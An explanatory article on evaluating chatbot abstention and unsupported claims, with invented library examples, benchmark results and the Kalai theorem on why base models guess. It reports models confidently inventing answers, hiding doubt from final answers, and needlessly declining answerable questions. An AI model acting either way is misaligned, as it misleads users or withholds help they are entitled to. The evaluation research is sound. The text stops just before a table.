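# Why chatbots rarely say "I don't know": abstention and unsupported additions in question-answering evaluations

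## What counts as an answer, a claim and an abstention

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask chatbots factual questions about tax, medicines or school places, and the chatbots nearly always answer, sometimes saying more than they have grounds for. A question-answering evaluation measures how good those answers are. The evaluator asks the model a set of questions and grades each response against a standard for what a correct response contains.

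The simplest tests compare a model's output with a single phrase. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for such tests, gives the example of a question about who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo, for which the dataset's answer is "the Imperial Family". On the toolkit's strictest measure, the output scores 1 if it matches those words and 0 if it does not. This method is adequate for a quiz but not for a chatbot's three-paragraph answer, because two paragraphs may be right and the third made up, or the chatbot may answer half of the question and admit that it cannot answer the rest. Evaluators therefore need terms for the parts of an answer, and they have to decide what to check each part against.

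### Answering from memory and answering from a document

Researchers call a test closed-book if the model receives only the question and has to answer from what it retained of its training text. In an open-book test, the model also receives a text that contains the answer, or a way to search for such a text. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) explicitly compares the two settings to school exams.

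How well a model answers from memory is a poor guide to how well it answers from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models separately on questions from memory, questions with a search tool, questions about images, and requests to be answered only from a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth from memory but fourteenth with a document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth from memory but second with a document. These models are now a generation or more old, but evaluators still can't assume that a score in one setting carries over to the other.

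In either case, the evaluator has a text to grade against, but in a closed-book test the model does not see it. For example, in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) generated 22,066 pairs of questions and answers from gov.uk, the UK government's website. They gave models some of the questions without the pages and graded the responses against the prepared answers.

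### A library card

The following example is an invention, and no such library exists. A town library publishes a leaflet about its cards, with four facts in it:

- A card is free for residents.
- Anyone under 16 needs a guardian's signature.
- A card is valid for three years.
- A replacement costs £2.

A parent asks a chatbot how to get a card for her 12-year-old daughter and whether the girl can borrow e-books. The chatbot has been given the leaflet and told to use nothing else. It states all four facts correctly, but then adds two statements that aren't in the leaflet: that the parent should bring the child's birth certificate, and that children can borrow five e-books at a time.

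The leaflet is the *source document*, the text that the evaluator treats as the authority on what a correct answer may contain. The evaluator needs a reason for choosing it. Majithia and colleagues argue that the government's own website is the only authoritative source for a question about a public service, and that grading against the open web would let in false and outdated pages.

A *claim* is one statement in an answer, small enough for an evaluator to judge separately whether it is supported. A sentence can contain more than one claim. "Bring her birth certificate and a form with a guardian's signature" contains two, and the leaflet supports only the second. The chatbot's answer to the parent contains six claims, four supported and two unsupported. An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the model adds without being asked and that the source does not support. Majithia and colleagues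 use "fact" for the statements they grade against and "claim" for the statements in a model's response. This distinction is useful because calling a statement a claim leaves open whether it is right.

Evaluators often grade responses against a *reference answer*, which someone has written in advance from the source. For the parent's question, it would contain the four facts in a few sentences. Reference answers are useful because public documents are written for everyone. A single gov.uk page may set out one rule for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens, and a grader working from the page would first have to work out which rules apply to the person asking. Whoever writes the reference answer has already done this. Grading this way assumes, as Majithia and colleagues openly state, that each reference answer captures everything in the source that the question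 calls for. If a reference answer leaves something out, a claim about it will count as unsupported even though the page supports it.

Few evaluators can afford to have people read tens of thousands of responses, so most use a *judge model*, a language model that grades them. In the memory test of Cheng and colleagues, the judge marks a whole response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a fourth label for responses it cannot classify. The judge of Majithia and colleagues marks each claim in a response as supported or not. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test of obscure facts on which several accounts exist, sorts responses into complete, partial and failed recall. A response fails if it contains a wrong answer or none of the reference answers, so a plain "I don't know" gets the same grade as an invented answer.

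### Declining all or part of a question

*Abstention* means declining to answer all or part of a question. The research survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal as a number between 0, where the model answers, and 1, where it declines outright, with partial abstention in between. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, including one that answers only certain aspects of the question. In one of its examples, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her but doesn't mention her weight. Medical knowledge alone can't determine the dose, so a reliable model would ask for the weight or explain that it needs it.

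The parent's question calls for partial abstention. The chatbot had grounds to explain how to get the card, but not to give any answer about e-books. An ideal answer would be roughly: "A card is free if you live in the area. Because your daughter is under 16, a guardian has to sign for her. The card lasts three years, and a replacement costs £2. I have no information about e-books, so please ask the library." Mentioning the birth certificate is a separate fault. The parent had not asked specifically about documents, so the chatbot had no question to decline and should have left the certificate out.

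A chatbot can also make the opposite error, *needless abstention*, which means declining a question, or part of one, that it could have answered correctly. If it had told the parent only to contact the library, it would have withheld four facts that were available to it. An evaluator who rewards every "I don't know" will encourage this error.

If the chatbot answers from memory, it may not need to decline. Its training text might have included the library's website, with the e-book limit, and then it could properly answer a question about e-books. An evaluator with only the leaflet would still mark the claim as unsupported, and couldn't tell from the leaflet whether the limit came from the training text or was a guess.

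Researchers also define abstention differently. For example, a chatbot might respond, "Children can borrow five e-books, but check with the library before you rely on this." Wen and colleagues list a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a form of abstention. Majithia and colleagues count it as an answer, reasoning that disclaimers are good practice and that gov.uk itself is full of them. But they count a response as an abstention if it only points out a mistaken assumption in the question, which some readers would call a good answer. Two evaluations can therefore report different abstention rates for identical responses, so their rates are comparable only if they define abstention the same way.

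A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a weapon may use much the same words as one that declines for lack of information, but the two kinds of refusal should be counted separately. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of questions to distinguish them. One template asks how to find a certain person's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should decline because there is no number to know. If the person is real and the number is private, the model should decline whether or not it knows the number. Kirichenko and colleagues also set aside refusals based on policy, safety or copyright, because they study questions that have no definite answer. An evaluator who counts both kinds together will credit a model with recognising the limits of its knowledge when it has only applied a content rule.

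### Unsupported, false and unhelpful

A claim is unsupported if the source does not back it, and false if it does not fit the world. A claim can be either one without being the other, as a few more invented details about the library show. Suppose that the library does ask for a birth certificate, that its limit for children is three e-books, and that last month it raised the replacement charge to £3 without reprinting the leaflet.

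| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A guardian must sign for a 12-year-old | Yes | Yes |
| A replacement costs £2 | Yes | No |
| Bring a birth certificate | No | Yes |
| Children can borrow five e-books | No | No |

The birth certificate is the case that evaluators most often get wrong. A model may add something true that the source omits, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that such additions often contain accurate information from elsewhere. The £2 charge is the reverse case, where the source fully supports a claim that is no longer true. *HalluLens* (2025) also gives time-sensitive knowledge as its example of text that is consistent with its source but wrong. Majithia and colleagues expect this problem to affect their own test almost immediately, because gov.uk changes constantly and their reference answers do not, so they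 plan periodic updates. Cheng and colleagues avoided most of it in their memory test by using only facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date.

A claim can also contradict the source rather than just lack its support. A chatbot that gave the charge as £3 would be right about the library but would contradict the leaflet. In a similar case from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the true year. Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluator wanted to test. If the task was to report what the document contains, the model failed.

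Much of the literature calls all of this "hallucination", a word with no settled meaning. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that an older convention applied the word to output that contradicts the input text or that a reader cannot verify from that text, while later work extended it to output that the model's training data does not support. "Unsupported" and "false" are more precise because each has a single meaning.

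Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the confusion can affect grading in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They took 300 questions with short reference answers, collected answers from three small models, and had a human annotator mark an answer as wrong only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. Judge models then graded the same 900 answers. With a prompt that in effect required support from the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 answers by one of the models, Mistral-7B, that the annotator had accepted. With a prompt about factual correctness that allowed true additions, it rejected 40 of the same answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so it apparently interpreted the first prompt more leniently than GPT-5.4 did. When the researchers removed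 the additional material from answers, the rate of such false alarms under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that true additions were a large part of the cause.

Short reference answers make the gap about as wide as it can be, because nearly any full sentence goes beyond a reference of two or three words. The gap should be narrower when the source is a leaflet or a web page. Valjakka and colleagues accept that checking for support may well be the right test when the task is to answer from a document. Support is also easier to check than truth, since anyone with the leaflet can see whether it contains a claim, while finding out whether the claim about the birth certificate is true means telephoning the library. But an evaluator cannot report unsupported claims as falsehoods.

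A supported answer is not necessarily helpful. Cheng and colleagues describe a request to summarise the main reasons for a fall in a company's revenue, and the response that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. The document fully supports that response, but the reader learns nothing from it. They use judge models to disqualify such responses, since a model could otherwise earn a high score by being vague. In the library example, a similar answer would tell the parent that children can get cards and that some conditions apply. Even the chatbot's actual answer includes the £2 replacement charge, which is of little use to somebody who does not yet have a card. An unsupported claim can also be the most helpful one in an answer, if it is true. If the parent does need the birth certificate, being told to bring it saves her a second trip.

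An evaluator who grades a chatbot on many questions like the parent's needs to find out whether the model declines when it should, whether each claim is supported, and how bad the worst answers are. In the parent's case, the model should have declined to answer about the e-books but did not. Majithia and colleagues found that models almost never declined questions about UK government services. Four of the claims in the parent's answer were supported and two were not. That single answer cannot show how bad the worst answers are, and neither can an average over a thousand answers, since a model may serve most parents well and still send a few to the library with mostly invented instructions.

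## Testing whether a model will decline to answer

Testing whether a model declines to answer when it should requires questions that it should decline, but many tests contain none. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues point out in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) that medical multiple-choice tests assume the model should always commit to an answer. Guessing never lowers a model's score on such a test, and the score doesn't show how the model would respond to a question that has no answer.

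### Choosing the questions

The table pairs each of six kinds of question that a model should decline to answer with a similar question that it should answer. The Dock Hill miners' strike never happened. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) generated the name for a test of invented things. The other examples are only illustrations.

| Kind | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
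| Unknown fact | Who was the first person to tame a horse? | Who was the first person to walk on the Moon? |
| False premise | Why did Marie Curie turn down her Nobel Prize? | Why did Jean-Paul Sartre turn down his Nobel Prize? |
| Missing context | How many buses does the school need for its trip? | A school is taking 300 people on a trip, and a bus seats 50. How many buses does it need? |
| Invented entity | When did the Dock Hill miners' strike begin? | When did Britain's General Strike begin? |
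| Underspecified request | Who won the final? | Who won the final of the 2018 men's football World Cup? |
| Correct option removed | Is the capital of Australia Sydney, Melbourne or Perth? | Is the capital of Australia Sydney, Canberra or Perth? |

A good response to the question about the horse admits that nobody knows. The one about Curie calls for pointing out that she accepted her prize, and "Who won the final?" calls for asking which final. The evaluator should write down in advance what counts as abstention for each kind of question, because someone looking only for admissions of ignorance will miss the correction and the request for details.

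Evaluators can make many of these questions by altering ordinary ones. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues copied problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question, including the figures needed to solve it. Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical questions with "I abstain", presenting the choice as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Jung and Gonen broke real names and technical terms into parts and recombined them to create terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". They then searched a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded every candidate that appeared in it, leaving 62,411 invented names and terms. A few may still refer to something real, because the collection is incomplete and stops in 2023.

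Kirichenko and colleagues also include questions that depend on personal opinion and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. The labels on the latter need regular checking. A question about a recent event may be unanswerable for a model trained in 2024 but easy for one trained two years later, and an evaluator who keeps the old label will mark the later model's correct answer as a failure to abstain.

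The answerable questions serve as controls, so they should closely resemble the unanswerable ones. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, checked this on SelfAware, a widely used set of both kinds of question. He trained a simple program to tell the two groups apart by their wording, without using a language model. It scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions sound philosophical, so a model could do well by declining any question that does. The same kind of program scored only 0.59 on CREPE, a set of questions people asked on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise.

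Pairs of questions that differ in only one way give a model even fewer clues about when to decline. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with software tools, using pairs in which one version of the task is safe to carry out and the other contains exactly one reason to stop. If a model stops in both versions, something other than that reason made it stop.

Controls can also mislead because a model may be unable to answer a question that has an answer. The five models that Wagner tested answered only 28% to 42% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, so declining one of those questions may well have been the right response. Measuring needless abstention therefore requires controls that the model can answer. One way to find them is to test the model beforehand, instructing it to give its best guess, and keep the questions it answers correctly several times in a row.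 Another is to use only well-known subjects, as Jung and Gonen did by choosing names and terms that occurred at least 500 times in their text collection.

### Telling an abstention from an answer

Once the responses are in, the evaluator has to sort them. The cheapest method is to search for phrases such as "I don't know" or "I can't answer". Suppose that the parent from the library example asks only how many e-books her daughter can borrow, which the leaflet does not cover. The following responses show how phrase matching goes wrong:

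| Response | Contains "I don't know"? | What the parent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet doesn't mention e-books, so please ask the library. | No | No answer |
| I don't know this library's limit, but usually it's five. | Yes | A guess |
| I don't know why the leaflet leaves this out. The limit is five. | Yes | A definite answer |

Phrase matching misclassifies the first and third responses, and it could get the second right or wrong. A longer list of phrases catches more abstentions but also mislabels more answers as abstentions.

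A trained classifier is a small program that learns from responses people have already sorted. It can recognise wordings that nobody thought to list, but it may misclassify responses when a new model declines in a new style. Kirichenko and colleagues recount that some earlier researchers instead measured how close a response was in meaning to other texts. Most recent evaluators use a judge model, which processes the question together with the response and can therefore recognise "Which final do you mean?" as a way of not answering.

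A judge model still needs a definition of abstention, and definitions differ most over hedged answers. The judge instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) class a response to an unanswerable question as an answer if it contains no disclaimer, no doubt about its own accuracy and no challenge to the question. "Usually it's five, but I'm not certain" contains a doubt, so it would not count as an answer. Under *AgentAbstain*'s rule for tasks, by contrast, a model that expresses doubts but still carries out the critical action has not abstained. This stricter rule seems better for factual questions too, at least where the reader is likely to act on the guess. Under either rule, it helps to record separately whether the response declined and whether it made any claims about the matter, so that readers who prefer a different rule can recalculate the rate.

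A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model abstained can miss false claims in the same response. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained on invented names and terms, and found that 23 (35.9%) still made specific factual claims about related subjects. They checked those claims on the web and found something false or non-existent in 11 of the 23 responses, or 17.2% of the whole sample. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that an abstention can't be assumed to be harmless. Some responses that count as abstentions in this test also fail to correct the false premise. If a model replies that no starting date is known for the Dock Hill miners' strike, it has declined to give a date, but the reader is left believing that the strike happened. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent abstention internally, also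 relies on a judge that detects only abstention and does not check whether the output is correct.

The detector needs testing against human readers. Jung and Gonen had four people sort 120 responses. Their detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the group at least as well as any one of the four did. Kirichenko and colleagues used a much smaller detector, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which matched human labels 88% of the time on responses from two models.

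A detector with 88% accuracy can badly distort a low abstention rate. Suppose that a model abstains in 100 of 1,000 responses, and that the detector misclassifies 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers. It will find 88 of the 100 abstentions but also count 108 of the 900 answers as abstentions, so the evaluator will report a rate of 19.6%, almost double the true 10%. If the model never abstained, the reported rate would still be 12%.

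The evaluator can correct for this if both error rates are known. Call the share of real abstentions that the detector finds its detection rate, and the share of answers that it mistakes for abstentions its false-positive rate. Then:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (0.196 − 0.12) ÷ (0.88 − 0.12), or 10%. A single accuracy figure is not enough for this calculation because the two error rates may differ. A detector that misses many abstentions understates how often a model declines to answer, and one that mistakes hedged answers for abstentions overstates it.

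To estimate both rates, people need to read enough of the responses that the detector classified as answers and enough of those it classified as abstentions. If a model abstains 5% of the time, a random sample of 100 responses will contain about five abstentions, which is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. The check should cover every model in the comparison, because a detector that works well on one model's way of declining may work badly on another's.

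### Reporting both rates

Here are invented results for a model that has answered 100 unanswerable questions and 100 controls. It could have answered every control correctly.

| | Declined | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unanswerable questions | 60 | 40 |
| 100 answerable questions | 5 | 95 |

The model abstained on 60% of the questions where it should have, and on 5% of the questions it should have answered. Both rates are needed to judge the model, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 100% on each, which is the best possible result for the first rate and the worst for the second.

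Some evaluators also report what share of a model's abstentions were right, which here is 60 out of 65, or 92%. That figure depends on the mix of questions. With only ten unanswerable questions beside the 100 controls, the same model would decline six of the ten and five of the controls, and the share would drop to 55%, while the two rates in the table would stay the same. Since a public chatbot presumably gets far more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, the share on a balanced test can overstate how often its abstentions would be right in public use.

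An experiment by Wagner shows how a false-premise test can mislead without sound questions as controls. He gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 real questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, all from CREPE. When he simply asked for an answer, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When he added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. For instance, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. A second small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so the instruction made it challenge more questions without making it better at telling which ones had false premises.

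Wagner detected these challenges by strict phrase matching, which may have missed corrections that a model included in an ordinary answer, so the zero at the start is a lower bound. The matching also did not show whether a challenge was right. When he compared the first model's explicit challenges with the corrections supplied in CREPE, an automatic check confirmed only 53% of them. Some of the rest were wrong corrections stated with confidence, and others were probably right but worded in a way the check missed.

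### What the tests have found

In AbstentionBench, the broadest test so far, Kirichenko and colleagues put over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to 20 models. They mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, because they found that models seldom abstained without reason. That share was close to 100% on one set of questions about unknown facts and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Models had the most trouble with missing details, false premises and matters of opinion. Larger models were hardly better. The average share barely changed among versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

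For AbstentionBench's best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning versions solved more problems, but their abstention was 24% lower on average. They often made up details missing from the question, and sometimes they expressed doubt in the written steps but not in the final answer. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics set and fell on another.

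Two pairs of models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general, and the evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. In Jung and Gonen's tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave meanings for invented terms 55% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium, so it abstained more often with more reasoning. Those figures exclude runs in which the model reached its text limit before answering, which happened often at the higher settings.

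The clearest evidence that models are reluctant to abstain comes from a medical test by Cocchieri and colleagues. The researchers removed the correct answer and included "I abstain" among the options, but the models still rarely chose it. They rarely abstained even in a version that hid the question itself. A model that can read the question may mistake a wrong option for the right one, but that can't explain its choice when the question is hidden. However, a list of options may itself encourage a model to pick one, so the result doesn't show how often a chatbot would decline a patient's question in ordinary conversation.

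Jung and Gonen's test is closer to ordinary conversation because the models write their responses freely. The researchers tested six models on all 62,411 invented names and terms and others on smaller selections, for 21 models in total. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of responses in which a model did not abstain. Among the six, it ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, so it would be false to say that models in general rarely decline, even within this group of older and mostly small models.

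The rate also depended on the wording of the question. Averaged over the six models, it was 16.2% when Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed on 3% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and on 35% when asked what they meant. With invented names of events, creative works and places, it failed about 29% of the time on both questions. An evaluator who asks only whether things exist will therefore sometimes underestimate how often a model fails when asked what they mean, which is the question people are more likely to ask a chatbot.

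Jung and Gonen also tested the models on common real names and terms. Most models abstained much less often on these than on invented ones, as they should. But the models that did best on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so part of their success may come from a general readiness to decline. Models behaved much the same on rare real names and terms as on invented ones. The correlation between abstention rates was 0.755 for invented and rare names and terms, compared with 0.322 for invented and common ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Invented names are therefore a fair substitute for obscure real ones, for which evaluators often lack a reliable answer to check against.

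### Models of autumn 2026

All these benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on AI models, has more recent figures. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Every question has an answer, but the questions are hard enough that even the best models fail about a third of them. The test therefore measures what a model does when an answer exists but the model does not know it.

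One of its measures is also called a hallucination rate, but it is a different fraction from Jung and Gonen's. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and five partly right, and declines the other 25, its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

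A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the September 2026 results page for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. The hallucination rate should therefore be read alongside the model's accuracy, just as the abstention rate on unanswerable questions should be read alongside the rate on control questions.

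Some leading models now decline far more readily than those in the older studies, according to the newest figures. In the October version of its test, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%. This means that Argon answered wrongly on 4% of the questions it did not get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. The lowest rate the company listed in April 2026 was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in October it removed questions that had become too easy.

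The same company also publishes a net score, which rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and is zero when the two are equal. At launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original version. A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by making fewer bad guesses, so a higher score alone is not evidence that it declines more often.

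The October leaders achieved their scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 comes third, with a net score of 46 and the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered more than a third. On the same assumption, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered only a tenth. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right, would then be nearly 70%, against Carbon's 11%.

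A newer model may also decline to answer less often than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

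Jung and Gonen noticed that current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often search the web before they answer, and that they often decline a question about an invented thing when the search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen expect searching to help less with rare subjects on which it finds a little information, and not at all where an organisation cannot allow searches for privacy or security reasons.

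A model that declines obscure questions may still accept a false premise. In the small models Wagner studied, the confidence with which a model produced its answer predicted fairly well whether the answer was right, scoring between 0.64 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The same measure predicted whether a CREPE question rested on a false premise little or no better than chance, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58. Larger models may do better, but Gemini 4's low hallucination rates come from a test in which every question has an answer, so evaluators cannot infer from them how it would respond to the question about Marie Curie.

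## Why models answer when they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered in all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had no record of the right one.

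Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models answer questions when they do not know the answer. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions as a chatbot and try to reduce its mistakes. The tendency to guess may begin in pretraining and persist through post-training because developers' tests reward guesses, or because the people who rate answers like confident ones. Other researchers look inside finished models for the parts that make them answer or decline. These explanations could all be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

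### Facts that appear once in the training text

Some of a model's errors come from errors in its training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Their argument, which they developed further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares writing a correct statement with recognising one.

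All the plausible statements of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, can be divided into valid ones and errors. In a hypothetical recognition test, half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "marked valid" if its probability is above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's misclassification rate is the share of items it marks wrongly.

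Each kind of mistake in the recognition test leads to errors in writing:

- If the model marks an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above the cut-off. The test presents each error with only half the cut-off probability, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test presents it.
- If the model marks a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement too little probability. A model that fits the text well places about as much of its total probability below the cut-off as the real text does. There are few valid statements to take up that probability, so most of it falls on errors.

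Together these give Theorem 1 of the *Nature* paper:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ errors) − calibration gap

The term in brackets is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as there are for a person's birthday. For a yes-or-no question the term is large and the formula is not very informative, so Kalai and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions separately. When they extend the theorem to a model that answers questions, the term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question.

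The calibration gap is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose average prediction of rain matches how often it rains. They expect the gap to be small after pretraining. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made that improvement.

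To see how the formula works, suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date as an error. That is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The calibration gap is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The error rate is therefore at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

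The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always replies "I don't know". If the real text always gave a date, the model's calibration gap would be 1, and the formula would no longer guarantee any errors. But the model would imitate the text very poorly, and pretraining penalises poor imitation. Adding some "I don't know" responses to the training text would not solve the problem either, because a model that matched this text would decline about as often as the text did and still guess in other cases.

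Kalai and colleagues calculate that a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are for people whose birthday is mentioned only once, about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for will be ones the text never mentions. The model has to guess these, though it may well have learned the ones mentioned once.

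The exact bound is lower than 20% because it subtracts three quantities: 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, a term that shrinks as the training text grows, and the calibration gap. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates, a perfectly calibrated model would make errors at least 18% of the time. For one million examples, the bound drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

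The result is consistent with how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in their training text. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by other researchers largely corroborate the link between errors and facts that appear once in the training text. Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat rare names much like invented ones also supports the link. An evaluator who asks only about well-documented subjects will therefore see less guessing than people who ask about obscure ones.

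Rarity does not account for every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, such as the author's web page and other works' reference lists, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. In the preprint, they also describe an error unrelated to rarity. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, probably because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spelled out the word first, counted correctly.

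Kalai and colleagues simplify their proof by assuming that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is random and can be written in only one way, and that the training examples resemble the questions the model will have to answer. They admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect real conditions to produce more errors.

More importantly, the theorem guarantees errors only for calibrated models, and finished chatbots often are not calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for some outputs over others. They state that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never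 make an error. The theorem thus explains why developers start with a model that guesses, but in principle they could train it to stop.

### Tests on which a guess costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have not done so because the tests they care about reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will earn ten points on average if it guesses every time, and none if it always abstains. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth more than an abstention, and a guess with no chance is worth the same.

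Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower because it declined so often, and there is no sign that it was less able to answer the questions correctly.

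The same researchers showed how making a model more careful could leave its developer worse off. They had four leading models of the time answer every SimpleQA question twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they agreed, the first answer was kept; otherwise, the response became "I don't know". The table shows the results. Its shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

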